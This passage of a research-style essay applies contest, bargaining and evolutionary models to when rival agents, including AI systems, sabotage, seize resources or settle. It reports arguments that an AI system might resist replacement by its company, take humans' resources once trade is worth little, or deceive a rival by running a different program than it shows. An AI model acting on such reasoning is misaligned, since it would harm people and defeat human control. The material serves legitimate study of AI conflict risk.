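| 10 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 12.0 |

Many real attacks fall somewhere between deprivation and seizure, because the attacker can use part of what it takes. If A can use a fraction *f* of the robots it removes, its threshold is

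*k* > (*N* − 1)/(1 + *f*(*N* − 1))

With five fleets, the threshold is 4 if A can use none of them, 2 if it can use a quarter, and 0.8 if it can use them all. Even a small amount of salvage makes attacks much more attractive in a crowded field. Having many rivals greatly weakens the case for deprivation but does little to weaken the case for taking resources, which is mostly what the formal models behind the default view are about.

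A similar threshold appears when nobody plans any harm and selection decides which habits spread.

### Who attacks whom

Real rivals are rarely equal. In the contest for shares, what matters is how much of the total an agent already has. Sabotage is better than self-improvement for A if

*k* > (*S* − *e*)/*e*

that is, if *k* is greater than the capability of all A's rivals divided by its own. Suppose fleet A has 30 robots and four other fleets have five each. *S* is still 50, but A's threshold is only two thirds, while each small fleet's threshold is 9. With *k* = 2, A gets 60.8 hours by adding a robot and 62.5 by disabling two of a rival's. A small fleet gets 11.8 hours by adding a robot and only 10.4 by carrying out the same attack. The largest fleet has most to gain from sabotage because it receives most of whatever its victim loses.

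This assumes that every fleet's effort is equally productive. If A became large because a day's work adds four robots to its fleet instead of one, its threshold rises to about 2.7 and it does better to keep building. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar model by Deutscher and colleagues, in which more able contestants get more from honest effort, so the weaker ones turn to sabotage.

The choice of victim depends on how the contest awards the prize. When the station divides its hours in proportion to the number of robots each competitor has, A gains the same from disabling two robots whichever rival owns them. When the whole prize goes to the best performer, and the expected scores are 10 for A, 12 for B and 4 for C, taking three points from B puts A in first place, while taking three from C leaves B in first place. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, found that abler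 members of an organisation face more attacks for this reason.

In *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, Münster (2006) proved that when three or more contestants compete and their results depend partly on luck, they direct most of their sabotage at whichever rival they expect to do best. Damaging one rival helps a contestant only if it has also beaten everyone else. A contestant that damages a weak rival will probably still lose to the strongest one, while a contestant that damages the strongest will probably beat the weaker ones anyway.

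In one version of Münster's model, sabotage completely cancels out differences in ability. This version assumes that each unit of sabotage does the same damage and that its cost depends only on how much sabotage a contestant commits in total. If every contestant puts some effort into its own work and into attacking each rival, they all have the same chance of winning. The most able contestants may then decide not to enter, because they would be attacked the most. Shubik's older model of a three-way duel has a similar result. The best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two both aim at him.

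Münster notes that in Chen's model, the contestant with the highest expected output doesn't necessarily suffer the most sabotage, because the damage from one attack depends on how many other attacks the victim already faces. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues found that sabotage between two players can be more intense when they are about equally productive, and that the more productive player doesn't necessarily face more of it.

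Changing how prizes are awarded can also change whom contestants attack. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that if everyone except the worst performer receives a prize, contestants do best to attack the weakest, since they need only avoid coming last. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that several prizes can make it easier to pick out the best performers, because the attacks move away from them. For example, fleets have reason to attack the fastest fleet if the owner rewards only that one, but if the owner scraps only the slowest, each has reason to make sure another fleet is slower.

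A contestant may also sabotage someone it isn't competing against yet. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005) models an elimination contest, in which the winners of one round meet in the next. With some combinations of abilities, only the most able player commits sabotage, to face a weaker opponent later, while with others nobody does.

### A prize that can grow

So far, the station has had a fixed 100 hours to give out, regardless of what happened to the fleets. If its owner instead adds capacity when more robots turn up, disabling a rival's robots also reduces the total supply of hours.

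Suppose the supply grows in proportion to *S* raised to the power *a*. When *a* is 0 the supply is fixed, and when *a* is 1 it doubles whenever the number of robots doubles. Extending the same calculation, the threshold for sabotage against one rival rises from *N* − 1 to

*k* > *N*/(1 − *a*) − 1

With two fleets and *a* = ½, so that four times as many robots would bring twice as much charging, the threshold is 3 instead of 1. If the supply starts at 100 hours and *k* is 2, A gets 53.7 hours by adding a robot and 52.7 by sabotage, so adding a robot is now the better choice. When *a* is 1, each robot brings its owner five hours no matter how many robots others have, so A's payoff is purely absolute and A gains nothing from sabotage.

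A can still gain from seizing B's robots after this change. When A captures two of them, the total number of robots and the supply stay the same, so A still gets 60 hours. The threshold for seizure rises only slightly, from one half to 1, as *a* goes from 0 to 1. A growing prize therefore protects well against deprivation but poorly against seizure. The calculation assumes that captured robots work as well for A as they did for B, and that B keeps building robots after losing some.

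Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a related model by Beviá and Corchón, in which players produce something together and divide it according to what each contributed. A player who sabotages the others gets a larger share of a smaller total, so sabotage hurts the saboteur indirectly by reducing what there is to divide, as well as directly through the effort it takes.

### Retaliation and detection

If B responds to an attack by disabling two of A's robots, A and B have eight left each. With only two fleets, they go back to 50 hours each and have both wasted a day. With five fleets they do worse, falling to 17.4 hours each while the other three rise to 21.7. An exchange of attacks in a crowded contest benefits the fleets that stay out of it, so the prospect of one gives A a further reason to leave B alone.

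Chowdhury and Gürtler note that retaliation can deter sabotage only if the victim knows who was responsible and the contestants meet more than once. Retaliation can also escalate the conflict, since the original attacker may strike back. The threat of it doesn't deter an attack that leaves the victim unable to respond. An agent that fears retaliation therefore has a reason to avoid small attacks, but also to make any attack it does carry out severe enough to prevent a response.

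Even a small chance of being caught can matter. Suppose A loses all its hours if the owner detects an attack. In the two-fleet contest, sabotage raises A's hours from 52.4 to 55.6, and a detection risk of about 6% cancels the gain. In the five-fleet contest, seizure stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 10%. These small risks are enough because A is risking its whole share to gain a few more hours. An agent that expects almost nothing from honest effort has much less to lose.

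The organiser of a contest can also make sabotage harder. Lazear suggested keeping contestants apart, and Amegashie reports his example of the American telephone company AT&T. Before its break-up, AT&T usually chose its president from a subsidiary rather than head office, apparently because candidates who worked in the same building sabotaged each other more. A firm can also consider outsiders for a promotion, because its own staff can outperform them but can't easily sabotage them. Another method is to hide who is in the lead, so that nobody knows whom to attack.

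Some contests have no organiser. As Chowdhury and Gürtler note, nobody designs the rules of a war. Agents without a common owner or an effective law have to compete under whatever payoffs already exist, so the economists' remedies may be unavailable where the incentive to do harm is strongest.

### Cheap destruction, misjudgement and rank

Someone who holds the default view could accept all this and reply that *k* is often very large. A program that took years to write can take minutes to delete. If a day's work could disable 20 robots, a threshold of 4 would not protect them.

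The benefit of such an attack is limited, though, because A can't destroy more than its victim has. Removing one of *N* equal fleets completely helps A as much as adding *e*/(*N* − 2) robots of its own. With ten robots per fleet, that is about 3.3 robots when there are five fleets and 1.25 when there are ten. In a crowded field, even an attack that took no resources and was certain to eliminate one rival would help A no more than a modest improvement to its own fleet. But A may go on to attack other fleets. Each one it removes lowers *N*, which makes the next attack more attractive, and when only two fleets are left, no amount of improvement would match having the station to itself. A large number of rivals therefore discourages a single act of sabotage more than it discourages a campaign by an agent able to eliminate them all.

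A further objection is that real agents don't know their payoffs as precisely as A does. If A believes it can disable five robots a day when it can disable only two, it will attack in the five-fleet contest, harming its victim and ending up with 20.8 hours instead of 21.6. Misjudgement can also make agents more peaceful. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models players who overestimate how much their effort affects the result. More overconfidence makes them try harder when it is low relative to the number of players, but less hard when it is high. It always attracts more players. The model doesn't include sabotage, but an agent that overrates its own work has less reason to damage anyone else's, and by Konrad's argument the extra players should discourage sabotage too.

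Agents may also care about things besides the official prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which people on a fixed wage sabotaged one another once they could see how they ranked, even though a better rank did not raise their pay.

An agent's incentive to sabotage a rival depends on which rank it wants. If A wants first place among five equal fleets, adding one robot is enough, while disabling two of B's leaves A level with the other three. If A only wants to beat B, adding a robot puts it one ahead and disabling *k* of B's robots puts it *k* ahead, so sabotage is better whenever *k* is above 1, however many other fleets there are.

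## The case that capable rivals settle instead of fighting

In the contest models, fleet A can add, break or capture robots, but it can't make fleet B an offer. If the fleets can talk, fighting starts to look like a mistake, because it uses up robots and repair time they could have kept. Two fleets that foresee how a fight would probably end can agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid those losses.

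Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars keep happening although they are costly. He argues that it isn't enough to give the common explanation that leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than it will cost them, because an opponent who also wanted to avoid the costs could have conceded as much without a war. An explanation must also show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting.

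### The range of deals

Suppose fleets A and B dispute all 100 of the station's weekly hours. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning them all, and each suffers damage worth 10 hours whether it wins or loses. A fight is therefore worth 40 hours to each on average. Any agreement that gives A more than 40 but fewer than 60 hours, and B the rest, leaves both better off than fighting.

In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of the fight to A and B as fractions of the prize. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer a settlement to a fight if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range as wide as their combined costs, *a* + *b*. This result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks few leaders do, since someone who kept accepting such gambles would eventually lose everything.

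The deal need not be fair. If A would win nine fights in ten, a fight would be worth 80 hours to A and nothing to B, so A could demand anything from 80 to 100 hours. A much stronger fleet can therefore take most of the station's hours by threat alone, without damaging any connectors. The argument predicts that capable rivals will avoid the waste of a fight, but a weak party may still lose nearly everything it had.

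Fearon's model also assumes that each side cares only about its own share. An extension that is not Fearon's gives each fleet the mixed payoff used earlier, its own hours minus *k* times its rival's. The range of deals then shrinks to (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*) of its former width. When *k* is one half, A's share has to lie between about 46.7 and 53.3 hours. When *k* is 1, each fleet cares only about how it compares with its rival, so damage that hits both equally doesn't matter to either. Only an exact 50–50 split is then acceptable to both, and they gain nothing by choosing it over a fight.

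### What each side knows

If A and B each believe they would win 70% of the time, each expects 60 hours from a fight, and no split can give both of them 60. They can't both be right. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. They could resolve it by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other to get a better deal.

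Suppose the odds are even and A's cost is 10 hours, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 4 or 20. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. If A demands 54 hours, B accepts in either case. If A demands 70, B accepts when its cost is 20 and fights when it is 4. The larger demand is worth 55 hours to A on average, halfway between 70 and the 40 it expects from a fight, so A makes it even though B is as likely to fight as to accept. Asking B for its cost wouldn't help. A fleet with a cost of 20 would keep 16 more hours if it could pass for one with a cost of 4, so A has no reason to believe the answer.

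Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

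Private information explains some conflicts better than others. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength quite well. He also describes how Britain became more confident during 1939 that it understood Hitler's aims, and fought because it did not want to satisfy them. Fearon himself knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose a war.

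### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or the only connector that fits both fleets' robots. If one fleet must get all of it and the other nothing, neither outcome lies between 40 and 60. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but doubts that it often does, because rivals can compensate the loser with something else, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

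Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. A fight over the connector is already a lottery, but one that also causes damage. If the fleets toss a coin for it instead, each has an expected payoff of 50 rather than 40. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and could still expect 40 from attacking. The fleets have no way to make the loser accept the result, which is a commitment problem.

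*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems, builds on Powell's argument. Two rivals could run a simulated war on software they both trust and give the prize to the winner. If one rival would win 70% of real wars, it would also win 70% of simulated ones, and neither side would suffer damage. The rivals would still need to give the simulator information about strengths they would rather hide, and the loser would still need to hand over the prize.

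### When power is about to shift

Suppose the hours are easy to divide and both fleets know everything relevant, but B is about to expand. A would win half of all fights today but only one in five after the expansion. The station will keep supplying charge for years, so nearly all the hours at stake come after the expansion.

If A attacks now, it gets 40 hours. If it waits, B will be able to get 70 by fighting, so B will never leave A more than 30. A therefore attacks, and B also ends up with 40. A binding promise of 45 hours for A would have left B with 55. B would make that promise today, but both fleets know that B would have no reason to keep it after the expansion.

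In symbols, let A's chance of winning be *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. Attacking now is worth *p*₁ − *a*. B will later be able to secure 1 − *p*₂ − *b* by force, so the most A can hope for by waiting is *p*₂ + *b*. Waiting is worse than attacking even in the best case if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *a* + *b*

that is, if the expected shift in power exceeds the combined costs of fighting. In the example, a shift of 0.3 exceeds costs of 0.2. Powell derived the general version of this condition. Fighting follows when the amount that the rising side can secure by force grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting. He showed that the same mechanism underlies earlier models of preventive war, prolonged civil war and coups.

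A smaller shift makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. If A's chance falls only to 0.35, B could leave A as many as 45 hours. But B might use its new strength to offer only 25, and if A expects that, it attacks today. The shift also has to be fast to cause a fight. If B grows slowly, it can compensate A out of each week's hours and never has to promise much about the distant future. An immediate payment doesn't depend on a promise about the future, which is one attraction of buying out a competitor.

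Pre-emption, here meaning disabling a rival because it may do harm later, covers two situations that political scientists distinguish. A preventive war is an attack on a rival that is growing stronger, while a pre-emptive war is an attack meant to strike first. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack by its rival. For instance, if Iraq had kept Kuwait in 1990 and gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have demanded a great deal in return for oil.

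The rising side can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its own strength. If B gave A enough robots to hold A's chance of winning at 0.35, the shift would no longer exceed the costs. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

Bargaining is harder when the prize is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands that he considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. A fleet that gave its rival the code to the warehouse door would run the same risk. Powell reports Fearon's proof that fighting need not follow if each small concession shifts power only slightly, because the stronger side can then demand a little at a time. Powell's own analysis deals with concessions that suddenly change the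 odds of winning a fight. These are more dangerous, but if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the odds must shift by at least 25 percentage points to make a fight certain.

Rivals can also end up fighting because keeping the peace uses too many resources. Suppose A and B split the hours equally, but each must spend 12 hours a week guarding its robots for as long as the other exists. Peace is then worth 38 to each, while a fight is still worth 40, because the winner no longer needs guards. Powell finds this reasoning in a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship, and that the country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

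These calculations treat each side as a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that a manager runs fleet A and benefits from its hours only while in the job. The manager has a 60% chance of keeping the job after an even split, so the deal is worth 30 to the manager. The chance is 90% after a victory, so a fight is worth 45 minus 10, or 35. The manager fights, although the fleet as a whole would do better to settle. Powell models the same problem with rival political factions. Artificial agents that work for companies or governments could inherit this problem from the people who instruct them.

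### Striking first out of fear

When striking first brings a large advantage, two rivals may be unable to keep the peace even though both prefer it to open battle. Fearon compares them to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather leave the other alone than face a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate later.

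Suppose whichever fleet strikes first wins 65% of the time. Attacking is then worth 55 hours to either fleet, and no split gives both that much. Powell explains this as another shift in power, because A gives B the advantage of surprise by holding back. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) draw the same equivalence, describing each side as choosing between striking first and letting the advantage pass to its opponent.

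With a smaller advantage, neither fleet would attack a rival that it knew to be peaceful. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggested that fear can still lead to a fight, through a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fleet A does not want to attack, but it worries that fleet B might. B knows that A might attack out of worry, which gives B a reason to attack. A can follow B's reasoning, so it worries more.

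The last column of the table shows how likely an attack by B must be for A to do better by attacking than by waiting. The two fleets start with an even split, each fleet loses 10 hours in a fight, and each is equally likely to win if both attack at once.

| Chance that the first attacker wins | Value to A of surprising B | Value to A if B surprises it | A attacks if it thinks B's attack is more likely than |
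|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35 | 45 | Never attacks |
| 52% | 42 | 38 | 80% |
| 55% | 45 | 35 | 50% |
| 59% | 49 | 31 | 10% |
| 65% | 55 | 25 | Always attacks |

How much rivals can distrust each other and still keep the peace therefore depends on how easy attack is relative to defence. This is the central argument of Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, whatever one state does to protect itself can make another less safe. The dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack, because a state can then protect itself without endangering others, and severe when attack is easier. Fearon distinguishes easier attack from the case where a new weapon only makes outcomes more extreme, so that total victory and total defeat both become more likely. In that case, rivals that mainly want to survive have more reason to avoid a fight.

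Fearon reports Powell's argument that mutual fear does not produce the spiral Schelling described when both opponents are rational. Fearon also thinks that two states that both prefer peace should be able to tell each other so. But a state planning a surprise attack would say the same thing, since it does better if its victim isn't ready.

Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. Before July 1914, the European powers had stayed at peace while holding the same weapons that later made their leaders anxious to move first. He thinks such an advantage mostly narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes any other bargaining problem more dangerous.

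### What the record of wars shows

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, not as a war of conquest. Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than fear of a surprise attack, but he cites Jack Levy's conclusion that they are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk war because they feared that Russia was growing stronger, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon takes this as a sign that the preventive motive worked together with misjudgement about what Russia would do.

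Taylor's judgement covers only wars that happened. Knowing how dangerous a shift in power is would also require counting the shifts that passed peacefully. Eisenhower, for example, considered a preventive war, but the United States never launched it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. The bargaining models are better at identifying when a fight is possible than at predicting whether one will happen.

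*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds, mainly because of commitment problems. Powell's condition supports this if success would bring a large, sudden advantage that the other states could foresee. A gradual or uncertain advantage would leave more room for deals.

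### Can artificial agents keep a promise?

Clifton expects advanced AI to change bargaining because artificial agents may be able to make more credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another in detail. If rivals fail to settle mainly because they can't trust each other's promises, these abilities could remove that obstacle.

One method is to let each side read the other's program. Clifton points to Moshe Tennenholtz's theory of program equilibrium, in which players choose programs that can inspect each other before acting. Suppose A submits a program that keeps to an even split if B's program is identical to its own, and attacks otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get 50 hours. B can't gain by altering a line, because A's program would detect the change and attack. In the shifting-power case, B would have to show A a program that still gives A 45 hours after the expansion.

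An agent could also rewrite its goals so that it valued keeping its word. Omohundro's talk described an agent that makes its threats credible by coming to value retribution, and the same technique would work for promises.

The weak point is the link between the program A reads and the robots B controls. B could show A one program and run another, or hide a second fleet. It could keep the agreement while a copy of its software, which had promised nothing, attacked A. B's owner could also update the program later. A person who breaks a promise remains the same person and has a reputation to lose, whereas an artificial agent may not control whether it is changed. For the promise to be binding, A would need to check which program is running, how many copies exist and who can alter them.

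Better commitment also brings a danger. Clifton discusses "commitment races", which resemble the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If A programs itself to fight unless it gets at least 58 hours, B does better to accept 42 than to fight for 40. But B has the same reason to commit first. If both commit at the same moment, their demands add up to 116 hours and they fight, although each would have accepted 50.

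Transparency can help a fleet spot a rival's dangerous commitment while it is being made, but it also makes such commitments more useful, because a commitment puts pressure on others only if they can see it. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

Humans and AI systems could make peace more valuable instead of relying on better promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts humans and future AI systems of roughly human ability into a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The law treats an AI system as its company's property. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this and has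 reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to disable it quickly. Salib and Goldstein add that such conflicts could arise even without any misalignment, because rival groups might each build an AI system that served their own interests.

They reject several obvious remedies. Threatening to punish the system adds little if it already expects humans to switch it off. A court could not enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave nobody to bring the suit. A right not to be shut down would help the system mainly at humans' expense, and humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

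Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Both sides would gain from each exchange, and a war would end the trade. Humans could repeal these rights, but they would lose the trade then as well.

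Their argument fits into Powell's condition, although they don't present it that way. If future trade is worth *t* to A and *u* to B, and any fight would end it, A is certain to attack only if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *a* + *b* + *t* + *u*

so trade works like an additional cost of fighting. In the shifting-power example, trade worth more than 10 hours to the two fleets together makes a deal possible again. In the first-strike example, where a surprise attack was worth 55 hours and an even split only 50, trade worth more than 5 to each fleet has the same effect. This also answers the objection that repetition couldn't save the gunslingers. Trade works by making the other party worth more alive, so it doesn't depend on the victim's being able to retaliate.

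Whether rivals settle then depends on how much the weaker side has to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain useful even if AI systems surpass them at every task, because of comparative advantage. A system that is a hundred times better than people at research and twice as good at bookkeeping may still do best by focusing on research and paying people to keep the books. But comparative advantage shows only that both sides can gain from some trade. If bookkeeping is worth 5 to the system and the land and energy that people use are worth 30, the system gains more by taking them unless it would lose at least 25 in the fight.

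Salib and Goldstein limit their main claim to moderately powerful systems, since a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans. But if people expect AI systems to become that powerful, they are in the same position as fleet A before B's expansion. They need a promise that will hold when trade with humans may be worth very little to the AI systems. Contracts signed today would make an early attack less attractive to both sides, but they might not protect humans later.

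Clifton also warns that AI systems may not behave like rational bargainers. Some may follow a messy set of rules of thumb, especially if their developers trained them by evolutionary methods, and such an agent could reject an even split without weighing it against the losses from a fight. Simulations with language models have produced both outcomes: Claude agents reached truces in one, and model-run firms broke their price agreements in another.

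## The case that selection rewards harm even without planning

Agents can bargain only if they can weigh a deal against a fight. Agents that follow fixed rules of thumb can't do that, but they may still end up harming their rivals if some outside process keeps the agents with the best results and discards the rest. Harmful habits then spread because the agents that have them last longer, whether or not any agent understands why.

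In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Software can meet these conditions, just as animals can. The warehouse fleets meet them if the owner replaces a poor program each month with a slightly altered copy of a better one.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by one with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. One market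 charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged nothing for errors but one unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote.

Accuracy started at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market that penalized errors heavily and fell to 10% in the one that penalized text heavily, where the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy moved from 38% to 67%, a change too uncertain to count as a trend. The rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

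Nobody in the second market paid for wrong answers, but selection for short answers still made them less accurate, because longer answers tend to be more accurate. These agents had no way to affect one another, though, and selection can favor harming rivals only if agents can do so. It also matters whether each agent is evaluated on its own or against the others.

### Spite in a small pool

Suppose an owner selects among programs that each run a delivery fleet. If the owner keeps every program that delivers at least 50 parcels a day, selection is on absolute payoff, and fleet A's program gains nothing when fleet B delivers fewer parcels. If the owner instead fills next month's pool with copies of each program in proportion to its deliveries, selection is on relative payoff. A's program then gets a larger share of the copies when B delivers fewer parcels, even though neither program has rank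 as a goal.

Suppose *N* fleets each deliver *w* parcels. A gives up *c* parcels to make one of the other *N* − 1 fleets lose *h*. A ends with *w* − *c*, and the others average *w* − *h*/(*N* − 1). A therefore outperforms their average if

*h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*

If the attack costs every other fleet *h*, their average falls by the whole of *h*, and A outperforms it whenever *h* > *c*.

The table applies this to the connectors from the warehouse example. Every fleet normally makes 60 deliveries. The attack reduces A's deliveries by five and a victim's by thirty, and the spare charging hours go unused.

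| | 3 fleets | 50 fleets |
|---|---|---|
| A's deliveries after the attack | 55 | 55 |
| Average of the others if A attacks one | 45 | 59.4 |
| Average of the others if A attacks all | 30 | 30 |
| Loss A must exceed when it attacks one | 10 | 245 |
| Loss A must exceed, per victim, when it attacks all | 5 | 5 |

In the pool of fifty, A would have to destroy more than 245 deliveries for the attack to succeed, but its victim has only 60. If A gives up the same number of its own deliveries to attack, no attack on a single rival can succeed in a pool of 13 or more. The condition resembles the *N* − 1 threshold for sabotage in a contest, but in the contest the attack raised A's own share of the charging hours. Here A's habit can spread even though A delivers fewer parcels than if it had left B alone.

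That makes the attack spite in the strict sense, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1970 how spite could evolve. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* summarises his prediction as requiring individuals to direct their spite only at those less related to them than average. In Hamilton's theory, an act spreads if its effect on the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness *r* between the two, exceeds the actor's own loss, *c*. For a harmful act the effect is −*h*, so *r* has to be negative, meaning the victim is less likely than an average member of the population to carry the same habit. In a small pool, A is itself part of that average. A's relatedness to itself is 1, and its relatedness values across all *N* fleets must add up to zero, so its relatedness to each of the others is −1/(*N* − 1). Hamilton's condition then gives *h*/(*N* − 1) > *c* again.

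The same letter describes Verner's suggestion that animals may defend territories larger than is best for them because this keeps others from limited resources. This spite doesn't depend on who the victims are. A fleet that booked charging hours it didn't need would do something similar, and might harm many rivals at once.

Biologists call a behaviour an evolutionarily stable strategy if no rare alternative can spread once everyone has adopted it. John Maynard Smith's original version assumed an infinite population, in which one individual's losses cannot change the average. Schaffer (1988) extended the idea to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. In a finite population, an individual with a rare alternative does well if it beats the average of the others, and its own behaviour can lower that average.

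Selection therefore favours habits that raise an agent's payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. In the earlier notation, where *k* is the weight an agent puts on a rival's loss, selection among *N* fleets produces agents that act as if *k* were 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1 with two fleets, one half with three and about 0.02 with fifty. Breaking B's connectors beat finding better routes when *k* was above one third, so selection among three fleets would favour breaking connectors, even if the owner paid every fleet by the parcel. With four fleets the two options tie, and with fifty, finding better routes wins easily.

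Once attacking rivals has become common, it can be hard to eliminate. Suppose each of three fleets attacks the next in a ring, so that each delivers 25 parcels a day. If A stops, its deliveries rise to 30, but those of B, which A used to attack, rise to 55. A is now below the others' average of 40, so its restraint doesn't spread. When all three fleets attack, the warehouse delivers 75 parcels a day, compared with 180 when none do. An owner with several warehouses could copy programs only from the most productive one, which would select against the attacks.

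The owner's method of picking programs can also affect whether harm spreads. After A attacks B in a pool of three, the scores are 55 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C. An owner who copies only the top fleet will copy C, which took no part, while one who scraps only the bottom fleet will remove B and keep A. With three or more fleets, harm to a single rival therefore spreads more easily when the owner eliminates losers than when the owner copies only the winner.

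Selection in small groups can also make settlements harder to reach. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that must choose between a peaceful division and a fight. The preferences that survive lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept if they cared only about their own payoffs. The earlier bargaining example illustrates the size of this effect. With *k* = 1/(*N* − 1), the range of acceptable deals shrinks to (*N* − 2)/*N* of its former width. Two rivals in a pool of fifty keep 96% of the range, while two in a pool of three keep a third.

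### Copying the most successful firm

A firm can harm every rival by selling more. Fernando Vega-Redondo's *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) models firms that make the same product and copy the output of whichever firm earned the largest profit. Now and then a firm tries a different output at random. In the long run, the firms produce so much that the price falls to the cost of making one more unit.

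Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. Neither could earn more by changing its output alone. Then A happens to make 35. The price falls to 35, so A earns 875 and B earns 750. A earns 25 less than before, but B earns 150 less, so B copies A as the more profitable firm. Each then earns 700. Similar accidents, followed by copying, raise output until each firm makes 45 units, the price is 10 and neither earns anything. Output stops rising there because any further increase would push the price below cost, and the firm making more units would then lose more money.

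Having many competitors doesn't prevent this, since a lower price hurts all of them. Customers benefit, though, because they now pay 10 instead of 40. The result depends on what the firms compare their profits with. If A used its own past profit, it would see a fall from 900 to 875 and go back to making 30 units.

Selection can lead to similar excess in a contest. Suppose two fleets compete for shares of 100 charging hours, and we measure their effort in charging hours of equal value. If each cares only about its own gain, each spends 25 hours' worth of effort, wins 50 hours and comes out 25 ahead. Under Schaffer's condition each spends 50, which uses up everything it wins. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* studies players that can stay out or pay to enter. Selection makes them enter more often and put in more effort than players who maximise their own payoff, and together they can spend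 more than the prize is worth.

### Parasites in Tierra

These models specify in advance what an agent can do to a rival. The biologist Thomas Ray left more of that open in Tierra, a simulated computer he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that he had written only to copy itself. The program and its descendants took turns on the processor, and random changes to their instructions supplied variation. Whenever memory filled up, the system deleted some programs, mostly the oldest first, though it deleted error-prone ones sooner. Ray did not score the programs, so they succeeded only by leaving copies.

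Parasites soon appeared. One kind had only 45 instructions because it had lost its copying code, and it ran a neighbour's instead. It took less time to copy because it was shorter. Its numbers fell when hosts became scarce, and some hosts evolved resistance.

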